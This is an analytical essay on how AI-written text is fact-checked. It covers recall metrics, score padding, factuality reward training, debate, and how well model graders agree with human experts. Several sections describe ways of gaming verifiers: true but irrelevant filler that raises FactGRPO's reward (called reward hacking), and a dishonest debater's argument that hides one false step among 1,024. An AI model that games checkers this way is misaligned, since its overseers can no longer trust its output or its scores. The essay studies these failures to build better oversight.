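Suppose the nap abstract contains four facts, and the two results on reaction times have an importance of 1 while the other two have 0.5. A summary that omits only the result for older nurses has a plain recall of 0.75 and a weighted recall of 0.67. Weighting correctly lowers the score, but a reader cannot tell from 0.67 that the missing fact limits the conclusion.

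Jafari and colleagues tested six models and concluded that current models do better on precision, the share of their claims that the evidence supports, than on recall. With all facts weighted equally, every model had higher precision than recall on two of their three datasets. On the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

It is unclear whether splitting up the search for omissions helps. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three methods. The first splits both the answer and its sources into statements and tests which statements entail which. The second generates questions and compares the answers found in each text. The third and simplest gives a model all the text at once and prompts it to identify what is missing. This simple method was surprisingly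 effective compared with the other two, although its results were less robust and less detailed. It also needs far less computation. By Dejl and colleagues' formula, the first method would need 13,900 comparisons between pairs of statements to check an answer with 20 statements against sources with 100 relevant ones.

*LongRecall* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its method splits answers into facts, narrows down the possible matches, and tests them for entailment. It measured recall substantially more accurately than model judges with long prompts about the whole text. The tasks may explain the difference. Checking facts one at a time suits matching an answer against a list of expected items, whereas Dejl and colleagues' methods also had to decide what was relevant.

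Deciding whether an omission misleads requires comparing the overall impressions readers would get with and without the missing information. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave a model all the facts from a news article and a subset of them, and had it judge whether the subset would give readers a significantly wrong understanding. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that openly available models often failed to compare a news preview with its full context. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters by contrasting what a reader would conclude from the preview with what the full context conveys, and it matched or beat a model with 235 billion parameters. The best remedy for misleading omissions is a better check of the whole text. A weak verifier can confirm that a summary lacks a given finding, but it needs to consider the whole text to judge whether the finding would have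 changed the conclusion.

### Scores that padding can raise

Many checkers report the share of claims that the evidence supports, and a writer can raise that share without correcting anything. A biography with five true claims and five false ones scores 50%. After the writer adds 15 obvious truths, such as that the person exists and has a job, it scores 80%.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models, one of them GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write trivial or repetitive text. One set of training examples consisted of trivial statements, and another repeated easy facts in different words.

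| Biographies (% of claims supported) | FactScore | FactScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.35 |

Even GPT-2 scored far higher with trivial statements than Mistral-7B did with ordinary biographies. Repetition did not help GPT-2, probably because a model has to know a fact about a person before it can repeat it.

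Core is a filter that Jiang and colleagues place between the decomposer and the verifier. It selects a set of claims in which no claim follows from another. To choose between overlapping claims, it gives each a weight:

weight = −log P(claim | platitudes)

The platitudes are statements that hold for nearly everyone, such as "this person breathes". A claim that is 99% likely given the platitudes has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 10% likely has a weight of 2.3. Core picks the set of claims with the largest total weight and scores only those claims.

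Core closes this gap without checking the whole text, because it can find a repetition by comparing two claims and a platitude by comparing one claim with a short list. But it relies on small entailment models that make mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim it stops every trick. On medical questions, Core also lowered Mistral-7B's score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

The effect of padding also depends on the aggregation rule. Padding does not reduce George and Stuhlmüller's count of unsupported claims, and it cannot raise a text's score under the weakest-link rule, so a writer judged by either rule does better by writing less.

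### Training against a claim-level score

Accidental errors do not depend on how the checker works, so a test on ordinary texts gives a fair estimate of how many will get through. That estimate is too low once someone selects texts because they pass. Suppose a verifier passes 5% of faulty texts. A writer who drafts 50 versions of a false account and submits any that pass will get at least one through 92% of the time, if the misses are independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Training a model to maximise the verifier's score also selects for texts that pass, over many thousands of texts.

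*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes what can go wrong. When a reward depends only on detail and precision, a model can score well with a long and accurate answer that has little to do with the question. The paper's own reward therefore includes a relevance score. With S supported claims out of T, it is

S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

where a and b are weights. Even with a set to zero, true padding pays. Five true claims out of five earn 0.83 from the first term, and 20 out of 20 earn 0.95.

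In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others designed to make models more factual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each one and scored its long answers with VeriScore. None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model, but its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average. Part of FAITH's training had rewarded short answers.

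Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant to the question. They found that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, which they describe as reward hacking. This shows that filler can raise the reward, but not that training taught the model to add it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote at length (the highest was 46%). On general instructions, leaving out irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13, a small difference in the direction expected if training had encouraged filler. The relevance filter was unreliable, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim. The FactGRPO run had only a tenth of the published training steps, so a model trained for longer could still learn to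 exploit the reward.

Other researchers build in safeguards against gaming. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a reward based on VeriScore that includes terms for detail and relevance, so that the model does not resort to very short answers. One training method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%, so that the model does not learn to favor an answer for its length. The verifier can also check whether each claim helps to answer the question.

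### Flaws that nobody can locate

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument in which almost every step was right. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

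Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how to construct such an argument. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater argues for F in two steps:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one step is wrong. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. The debater then defends each step in the same way. To defend A, they pick another uncertain statement B and claim

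- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Suppose an argument has two steps, exactly one of which is false. One step, A, can be split into "A or B" and "A or not B", where B is a statement whose truth is uncertain. If A is true, both new steps are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false, depending on B. Splitting the other original step the same way gives four steps, of which exactly one is false. If the splitting continues until there are 1,024 steps, only one is false, and anyone who cannot settle the uncertain statements should consider each step about 99.9% likely to be true.

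A verifier that judges one step at a time would accept every step. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the argument a score of about 0.37, but an honest argument of 1,024 steps would get the same score if the verifier were equally sure of each step. The two arguments differ only in how their errors depend on one another. In the dishonest argument, exactly one step is always false, so the probability that all the steps are correct is zero. Thoroughly checking 100 randomly chosen steps would find the false one only about 10% of the time.

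Checking claims about how the steps relate or whether the argument is complete does not help either, because the steps fit together and nothing is missing. Reading the whole argument at once does not help if the reader cannot tell whether the individual steps are correct. Barnes and Christiano also found no reliable sign that distinguished dishonest physics arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and a single error can make them fail just as easily.

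Summaries mostly avoid this problem because they contain few claims, and each can usually be confirmed or refuted from the source. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their full arguments for a model to search for flaws. That is factored verification, and it works only if the argument is short enough to write out and the checker can recognise the bad step.

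The best available remedy for longer arguments is the mathematical one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where one debater splits the problem and the other estimates how likely each piece is to be true. The argument must also be stable, which roughly means that small errors in those estimates do not overturn the conclusion. The argument with 1,024 steps is not stable, because a doubt of 0.1% about each step is enough to make the conclusion unreliable. The case for a program backed by many overlapping tests can be stable, because the tests together are convincing even if no single test is.

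The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation, but the method also rejects honest arguments that are unstable. For some problems, every efficient way of splitting them is unstable, so the method cannot distinguish a true argument from a false one.

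## How graders of long answers compare with human checkers

A chatbot's answer is usually short enough for a model to check every claim in it, so the result depends mostly on whether that model detects the false ones. OpenAI measures its own models' factual errors this way, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on GPT-5's safety tests, describes two versions of the grader.

One version grades answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The grader, a model with web access, extracts the claims from an answer and looks for major and minor factual errors. People who independently assessed the extracted claims for OpenAI agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

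The other version grades long answers to two public sets of questions, LongFact and FactScore. OpenAI's earlier model o3 lists the claims relevant to the question, and a program groups them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 runs up to three web searches per claim and marks each claim true, false or unsure. This instance also receives the whole answer, with instructions not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the answer itself. This guards against false alarms when the decomposer changes a statement's meaning. It does not help when the decomposer drops a false detail, because o3 then has no claim about that detail to check. OpenAI published the prompts for this version, but no comparison with human checkers.

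### What 75% agreement means

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader or the people are more accurate. If the grader were right about 90% of claims and people about 80%, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). They would also agree on 74% if those accuracies were swapped. OpenAI therefore had to inspect the disagreements to find out who was right, but it does not report how many there were or how often the grader was right. If the inspectors read the grader's reasons first, those reasons may have swayed them. The same risk applies to the 66% of GPT-4's flags that George and Stuhlmüller confirmed.

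The inspection also could not find errors that both the grader and the people missed, because those count as agreements. The people judged only claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison does not cover errors lost in extraction.

The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published error rates. In the card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the grader finds errors in 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version and 12.9% of those made by GPT-4o. If the grader flagged 12.9% of the claims in the comparison and people flagged fewer, the two would disagree on less than 26% even if they never flagged the same claim. To disagree on 25%, they would have to flag almost entirely different claims. More probably, the sample contained more errors than ordinary conversations do, or the comparison counted it as a disagreement when one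 rated an error "major" and the other rated it "minor".

OpenAI has since changed the test. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. As a hypothetical example, if the error rate per claim fell from 10% to 7.7% while the number of claims per response rose from 10 to 13, about 65% of responses would contain an error in both cases.

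The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that such a test should slightly favour any new model, since it consists of cases where older models failed. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also measures whether the new model repeats the error the user reported. This is easier to judge because the grader knows what to look for, although users can be mistaken too.

Neither card's section on hallucinations describes the grader or compares it with human checkers. Both cards mention problems detecting fabricated facts in a separate set of tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms. For GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that the judge has lower precision in this category.

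### High agreement with most errors missed

Agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and a grader gives these verdicts:

| | Grader accepts | Grader flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the correct labels on 950 of the 1,000 claims (95%), but a program that accepted every claim would do equally well. The grader misses 40 of the 50 errors, a recall of 20%, and 10 of its 20 flags are right, a precision of 50%. Its balanced accuracy is 59% and its kappa is 0.26.

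*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers by having them compare 621 sentences from AI-written research reports with the wider scientific literature. SAFE splits a text into small facts and judges them from search snippets. GPT-Researcher searches repeatedly and combines what it finds. DeepFact-Eval, the paper's own system, keeps each sentence whole, reads the report for context and searches the documents it retrieves for answers to detailed questions. All three ran on GPT-4.1.

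| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Supported sentences accepted (%) | Unsupported sentences caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9 | 40.6 | about 80 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 98.9 | about 22 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 88.2 | about 75 |

(The last column follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

GPT-Researcher is 13 points more accurate than SAFE, but it misses almost four out of five unsupported sentences, so it would be little use for finding errors. SAFE raises so many false alarms that the real errors would be hard to pick out. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

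A validation should therefore report the share of unsupported claims that the grader catches, the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, and the number of each kind in the sample. A reader can use these figures to calculate the agreement rate, the precision and a corrected error rate for new texts. The agreement rate alone is not enough to calculate the other two.

Measuring a grader's recall, the share of errors it catches, takes the most work because people have to search for errors among the claims it accepted, preferably without seeing its verdicts. If they check 100 of the 980 accepted claims in the example above and find four errors, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate among accepted claims runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. Even if the ten correct flags are certain, the grader's recall could then be anywhere from 9% to 39%. Planting known errors takes less work, but invented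 errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

### Re-examining only the flagged claims

Because of this cost, some validations measure only precision. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, had AI agents rewrite 51 computer science papers from a summary of about 460 words, together with the original tables, figures, references and, where available, code. They then compared each new paper with the original in two stages:

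1. GPT-5.4 extracts the claims from every section except the conclusion. It labels each one supported, neutral (missing from the original but compatible with it) or contradictory, and divides the contradictions into major and minor ones.
2. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-examines the contradictory claims using the original paper's source files, and can relabel them as supported or neutral.

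The researchers checked 97 major contradictions by hand and found that 96% were genuine (95% confidence interval about 90% to 98%). They did not measure recall, because finding every error in a paper would have taken too much work.

The second stage can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a miss. If the first stage flags a share c of the contradictions and the second stage keeps a share k of those flags, then

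final recall = c × k

which can never be higher than c. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contradict the original. The first stage flags 35 of them along with 19 sound claims, and the agent then clears 17 of the sound claims and, by mistake, one real contradiction.

| | After the first stage | After re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions flagged | 35 | 34 |
| Sound claims flagged | 19 | 2 |
| Precision | 65% | 94% |
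| Recall | 70% | 68% |

The agent never checks the 15 contradictions that the first stage missed. If it also received a random sample of accepted claims, its results would at least give an estimate of how many contradictions the first stage misses.

Miyai and colleagues argue that precision is enough for comparing models, but this holds only if the grader misses a similar share of each model's errors. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, and its own papers had the fewest major contradictions, averaging 3.0 per paper compared with 10.4 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Part of that gap may exist because GPT-5.4 makes the same mistakes when grading as when writing. To explain the whole gap, it would have to catch its own errors less than a third as often as Claude's, which seems unlikely. A smaller bias could still reverse a close result, such as 10.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 10.2 for GPT-5.

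Indirect evidence suggests that the counts reflect real errors. In a test with 12 papers, Miyai and colleagues gave the agents a longer summary of about 1,500 words, which should leave them less to invent. The count for Sonnet 4.6 fell from 9.8 to 2.3.

The counts also cover fewer kinds of error than George and Stuhlmüller's did. An invented detail that is consistent with the original paper is classed as neutral here, though their definition would make it unsupported. Overly strong generalisations count as minor contradictions, which the published totals leave out.

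### Checking the splits and the verdicts in veterinary answers

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, tested the splitting stage as well as the verdicts. Their grader checks answers to veterinary questions against the cited excerpts, which average 128 characters. A model splits each segment of text between citations, usually about a sentence, into claims. The verifier then judges all of a segment's claims in one reply. In a separate prompt, the model rates from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Two of the researchers work for PrimVeterinary, the company whose question-answering system supplied the questions.

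The score for a text is

score = 1 − Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢᵖ

where wᵢ is the harm rating of claim i, vᵢ is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if they do not, and p is 2.426. With this exponent, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose a sentence contains a drug dose, rated 5, and the number of dogs in a study, rated 2. If only the dose is unsupported, the sentence scores 0.10, and if only the number of dogs is unsupported, it scores 0.90. A plain share of supported claims would be 0.5 in both cases.

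The researchers inspected the splits of 120 randomly chosen segments and found problems in 11. The decomposer had slightly changed the meaning in five, not split the text fully in three, left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved in two, and written an uninformative claim in one. The researchers corrected the 11 splits and reran the rest of the procedure. The scores of those segments changed by 0.07 on average, and only three changed by more than 0.1. The average change over all 120 segments was 0.006.

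This result is much better than the frequent splitting errors in Hu and colleagues' experiments would suggest. The segments were short, with about four claims each, and the decomposer saw the preceding text, which helps it resolve references. The small change in the score shows that these splits hardly affected the grader's verdicts, but the verdicts could still be wrong.

To test the verifier's verdicts, Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary experts, at least one of them a practitioner with three or more years of experience, judge each of 4,986 claims. They then measured the rank correlation between the average expert verdict and the verifier's, where 1 means that both put the claims in the same order. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.78 as the verifier, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.75. Gemma 4, an openly available model with 31 billion parameters, came close at 0.72, but two other small models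 reached only 0.45 and 0.40.

A correlation doesn't show whether the models and the experts are equally strict. The experts found almost half of the claims unsupported by the excerpts, while some of the weaker models rejected only around 20%. Even if all of those rejections were right, such a model would miss more than half of the claims the experts rejected. For a vet who relies on the grader, the share of missed claims is more informative than the correlation.

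Kartáč and colleagues also asked models to score a whole segment in one step. These scores correlated much less with the experts' combined scores, for example 0.33 instead of 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence for splitting segments into claims, because no expert rated a whole segment. The researchers used their own formula to compute the combined scores from the experts' ratings of individual claims, and the one-step models had to approximate the result.

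### When the experts are wrong

The experts in the veterinary test agreed with one another only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa, was 0.62 for whether the excerpts supported a claim and 0.46 for the harm ratings. Even when experts agree, they can all be making the same mistake.

Huang and colleagues measured the experts' accuracy directly. They recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge who had published research in the relevant field. The specialists proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and each specialist checked the three of six reports they felt most confident about. The researchers knew the answers in advance for a quarter of the sentences each specialist received. Most of these were real sentences with a planted error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew that the task contained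 hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden test sentences correctly (60.8%). Of these sentences, 120 contained planted errors, so flagging every sentence would have scored 84%. If each verdict was either "supported" or "unsupported", the specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, depending on how many of their mistakes were false alarms.

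The task was harder than checking a summary against an abstract, because the specialists had to search the literature themselves, and verifying a single claim can take hours. Elicit's contractors had an easier task but less expertise, and they agreed on unsupported claims only 38% of the time. For reports of this kind, a good grader can score poorly against human labels. A perfect grader would agree with these specialists on 61% of the test sentences, and a grader that made the same mistakes they did would agree with them more often.

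The specialists did much better when they reviewed a model's work. In three further rounds, they saw a model's verdict and its reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided which was better supported. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%, with a stronger checker in each round. Huang and colleagues' percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts:

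| Before the review | Sentences | Correct after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model was right about 104 of the sentences, or 73%. The specialists reached 80% by accepting most of its good corrections and rejecting most of its bad ones. This is encouraging for the idea that critiques can help people supervise models, although looking at the same sentences a second time may also have helped the specialists.

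The last row shows the same limit as the second stage of Miyai and colleagues' procedure, which is that a review of disagreements cannot correct a mistake both sides share. Such a review also biases estimates of a grader's accuracy upwards. When Huang and colleagues audited DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with SciFact's labels, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of those labels may well be wrong, but such an audit can only raise the estimate, because cases where the system matched a wrong label still count as correct.

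Later rounds corrected some of the shared mistakes, because stronger checkers disagreed where the first one had not. After the last round, 13 of the 143 test sentences still had the wrong label. The researchers could count these only because they already knew the answers. In the rest of the benchmark, any mistake shared by the specialists and all the checkers would remain in the labels.

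## Whether checking in pieces is easier than answering in pieces

Ought expected checking to be easier than answering, and *Verifiers*, a page of its tutorial on splitting up tasks, says that it often is. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Both sources are describing whole tasks, and it is less obvious that checking is still easier when a weak base node does both jobs in pieces.

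Consider a trial that compared the antibiotic azithromycin with a placebo. One model receives the full paper and must answer the question "What was the placebo?" Another receives the paper with a finished answer to check: "The placebo was the same liquid without the antibiotic, in identical bottles." The argument that the second model has the easier job rests on four premises:

1. The text already supplies the claims, here one about the liquid and one about the bottles. The answering model has to work out what to ask.
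2. Each claim depends on a bounded part of the source, such as one paragraph on methods.
3. A weak base node can judge a claim against that part.
4. A simple rule combines the verdicts, whereas partial answers have to be assembled into a new answer.

### Deciding what to ask

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model devise its own subquestions. The model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from memory. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In the factored version, the procedure was:

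1. The model lists subquestions, such as when each band formed. A subquestion can refer to the answer to another one.
2. It answers each subquestion that does not depend on another in a separate context, without seeing the original question.
3. It puts those answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It answers the original question from the list of subquestions and answers.

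In a second version, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous reply. In a third, it reasoned freely in a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which here means how well the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. They planted a mistake in the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and they had the user suggest a wrong answer to see how far accuracy fell.

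| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7 | not applicable | −16.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | −21.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6 | 28.7 | −29.1 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8 | 33.6 | −9.2 |

The last two rows show the effect of isolation most directly, because the model wrote subquestions in both. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower with separate contexts (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7 points). This may be partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without seeing the original question. When it got no useful answer, it sometimes asked the same thing again.

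Isolation had the opposite effect when ChatGPT checked summaries for George and Stuhlmüller. Giving each claim its own prompt raised accuracy by 7.9 points compared with having the model list and check all the claims in one reply. This contrast fits the first premise, since a claim from a finished text may need less context than a question the model has to invent. But the models and tasks differed, and only ChatGPT had a source to consult.

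Answering in pieces reduced accuracy, but when a model's answer depends on its written subanswers, an overseer can see how the model reached it and which step to correct. Checking a finished text cannot show this. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterated Decomposition* that this matters most for tasks such as long-range forecasts, whose quality depends on assumptions and reasoning that a reader cannot judge from the result. Answering in pieces could therefore be worthwhile even if it is harder.

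One objection to the first premise is that splitting a text into claims is a kind of writing. Lu and colleagues used much larger models to split texts than to judge the claims, because they thought splitting required a deep understanding of a claim's meaning and grammar. If only a strong model can split the text, a weak model can't check it alone.

Splitting is still a more limited writing task than answering, because the content is already there. When Kartáč and colleagues inspected their splits of veterinary answers, they found some minor faults but no invented or missing content. A program can also split a text at the full stops without a model. *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* (2024) splits HaluEval summaries this way and checks each sentence. On SciFact, its divide-and-conquer method raised F1 from 72% to 77% in one set of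 results and from 69% to 81% in another. In the second set, recall rose from 55% to 86% while precision fell from 94% to 77%, so the method produced fewer false negatives but more false positives.

### Finding the placebo in a trial report

The second premise depends on someone finding the right part of the source. Reppert and colleagues at Ought faced this problem when they built programs for Elicit that answered questions about papers. One program read the full text of a randomised trial, determined whether the trial had used a placebo and, if so, described the placebo.

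The first version used a small ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraph, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. It correctly answered whether there was a placebo for 34 of 48 trials and correctly described five of the 20 placebos. In all 14 wrong answers it missed a placebo, and each time the ranking model had not picked the passage that stated most clearly that there was one. The ranking model could also find a mention of the placebo but miss its description. For a trial of vitamin C, it picked a passage comparing results in the vitamin C and placebo groups instead of the one that said the placebo was dextrose in water.

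The final program used two methods to reach the yes-or-no answer. In the first, the model listed the groups in the trial, described each, and considered whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. In the second, the model judged whether each paragraph indicated that the trial had used a placebo. A fixed rule then returned "yes" if at least one paragraph indicated a placebo and none indicated that there was no placebo, and "no" otherwise. To describe the placebo, the model compared paragraphs in pairs, ranked them by relevance and answered from the top-ranked ones.

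| Method | Correct on whether there was a placebo (48 trials) | Placebo described correctly (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from one selected paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| Put as much of the paper as fits into one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final program | 98% | 65% |
| Search for keywords | 94% | 10% |

Almost all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the second route, which resembles checking more than answering. The model in effect compared one fixed claim, "this trial used a placebo", with one paragraph at a time, and a rule combined the verdicts. The open-ended part remained much harder. The program got seven of the 20 descriptions wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for its 65% accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%.

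This is only weak evidence that checking in pieces is easier, because a simple keyword search did almost as well on the yes-or-no question. Reppert and colleagues chose the task partly because they expected it to be fairly easy. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, since the final program read the whole paper while the first version answered from a single paragraph. Text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including its answer, so a current model that can read the whole paper at once might gain much less from splitting.

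The program also needed a lot of human help. In each round, a developer ran it on papers with known answers, inspected the record of every model call, found the step that had failed and rewrote it. Two hired workers separately wrote each reference answer, and an Ought employee usually had to make substantial changes. The developers based the route through the trial groups on how they read papers themselves, but it contributed almost nothing. Reppert and colleagues do not report the total hours of work. They report the final results on a held-out test set, but they also analysed 14 errors from the first version, which is the number of errors that version made on the test set. If they studied those errors before finishing the program, the test was not fully independent.

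In a second task, the program had to report how well the participants in each group of a trial kept to their treatment. The first version was right 53% of the time, and the best later version 70%. When Reppert and colleagues gave the first version's answering step the correct passages, it was right 77% of the time. About half of the first version's errors therefore came from failing to find the right evidence, and the rest remained even when the model had it.

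A verifier that receives the wrong passages will fail too, so checking and answering both depend on finding the right evidence. Checking probably has a small advantage here, because a claim that mentions dextrose gives a search program a specific term to look for, while the question "What was the placebo?" does not. Small models can also help with the search. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), the small model Flan-T5-Large wrote questions to guide the search for evidence on claims about numbers. This improved macro-F1 by 3.6% over searching with the claim itself, a slightly larger gain than that of two methods that used GPT-3.5.

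### Recognising a correct answer

A weak base node that has the right passage must still be able to judge the claim. For some problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point once. With 20 points there can be up to 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, but checking a proposed one takes only 20 small steps, each confirming that two consecutive points are connected. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained models based on the small Pythia-1B to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. The models learned to do this without learning to produce valid cycles.

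The evidence on ordinary text is less clear-cut. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities of the same OpenAI models: writing a summary of one aspect of a passage, judging whether a summary has a flaw, and writing a critique. They put these on one scale by measuring the quality of the resulting summaries:

- G is the average quality of a summary the model writes.
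- D is the quality when the model writes two summaries and its own flaw detector picks one.
- C is the quality when people choose between the two by the severity of the flaws in the model's critiques.

If a model could not tell its better summaries from its worse ones, D would equal G. Saunders and colleagues consistently found that D and C were higher than G, except on tasks the models could not do at all, so the models could recognise some faults they had not avoided. On summaries, D was also higher than C, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that a critic may detect that something is wrong without being able to explain it to a person. On addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions, however, C was higher than D.

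The models are old, and the human ratings behind the summary results were imperfect. In a related test, people asked to find flaws planted in misleading summaries found 27% of them unaided and 45% with model critiques. Saunders and colleagues had the models judge whole summaries, so the results support the idea that judging text is easier than writing it, but not that judging it in pieces is easier still.

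Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested a different kind of recognition by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then asked the models either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right. In every model family, the models learned to recognize the right cure before they learned to name it, and recognition faded less than naming when training continued on unrelated facts.

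After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers in yes-or-no questions. They also tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The commercial models could neither recall nor recognise facts about poorly documented events. With better coverage, they could recognise the facts but not recall them, and with better coverage still, they could do both.

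This gap concerns memory, because the models had no source to consult. A verifier that has never come across Hoibalbali can still check the claim if a document in its prompt names the cure. Memory may even hinder it, since a model that remembers an outdated answer could accept a claim that the document contradicts. We can therefore infer little from Davidson and colleagues' results about how well a weak model can check a summary against an abstract. Small specialised verifiers such as MiniCheck provide better evidence for the third premise, because they came close to GPT-4 when they had the source.

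Weak verifiers face a further problem when they check stronger models. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Verifiers caught mistakes less often when a stronger model had written the solution, and they accepted correct solutions from stronger models only slightly more often.

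A verifier's ability to solve problems mattered most at medium difficulty, where verifiers that could solve more of the problems also judged solutions better. On easy problems, more ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When the writer was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because neither filtered out many wrong solutions.

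These results are discouraging for scalable oversight, but the experiment does not test the conditions in which factored verification is supposed to help, because the verifiers judged whole solutions and had no source. A strong model's false claim may be less convincing to a verifier that can compare it with the passage it misreports than to one relying on memory. Subtle overstatements are more worrying, because a weak verifier may overlook them even when it has the passage.

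### When checking is harder than producing

Checking is harder than answering for some problems. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Familiar examples such as Sudoku have solutions that are easy to check, so they cannot show that checking is easier in general.

One reply is that a checker does not have to accept everything that is correct. If it is unclear whether a program stops, the checker can ask for a simpler program or a proof. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but showing that the product has exactly two prime factors can be very hard. It is much easier if the author supplies the factors.

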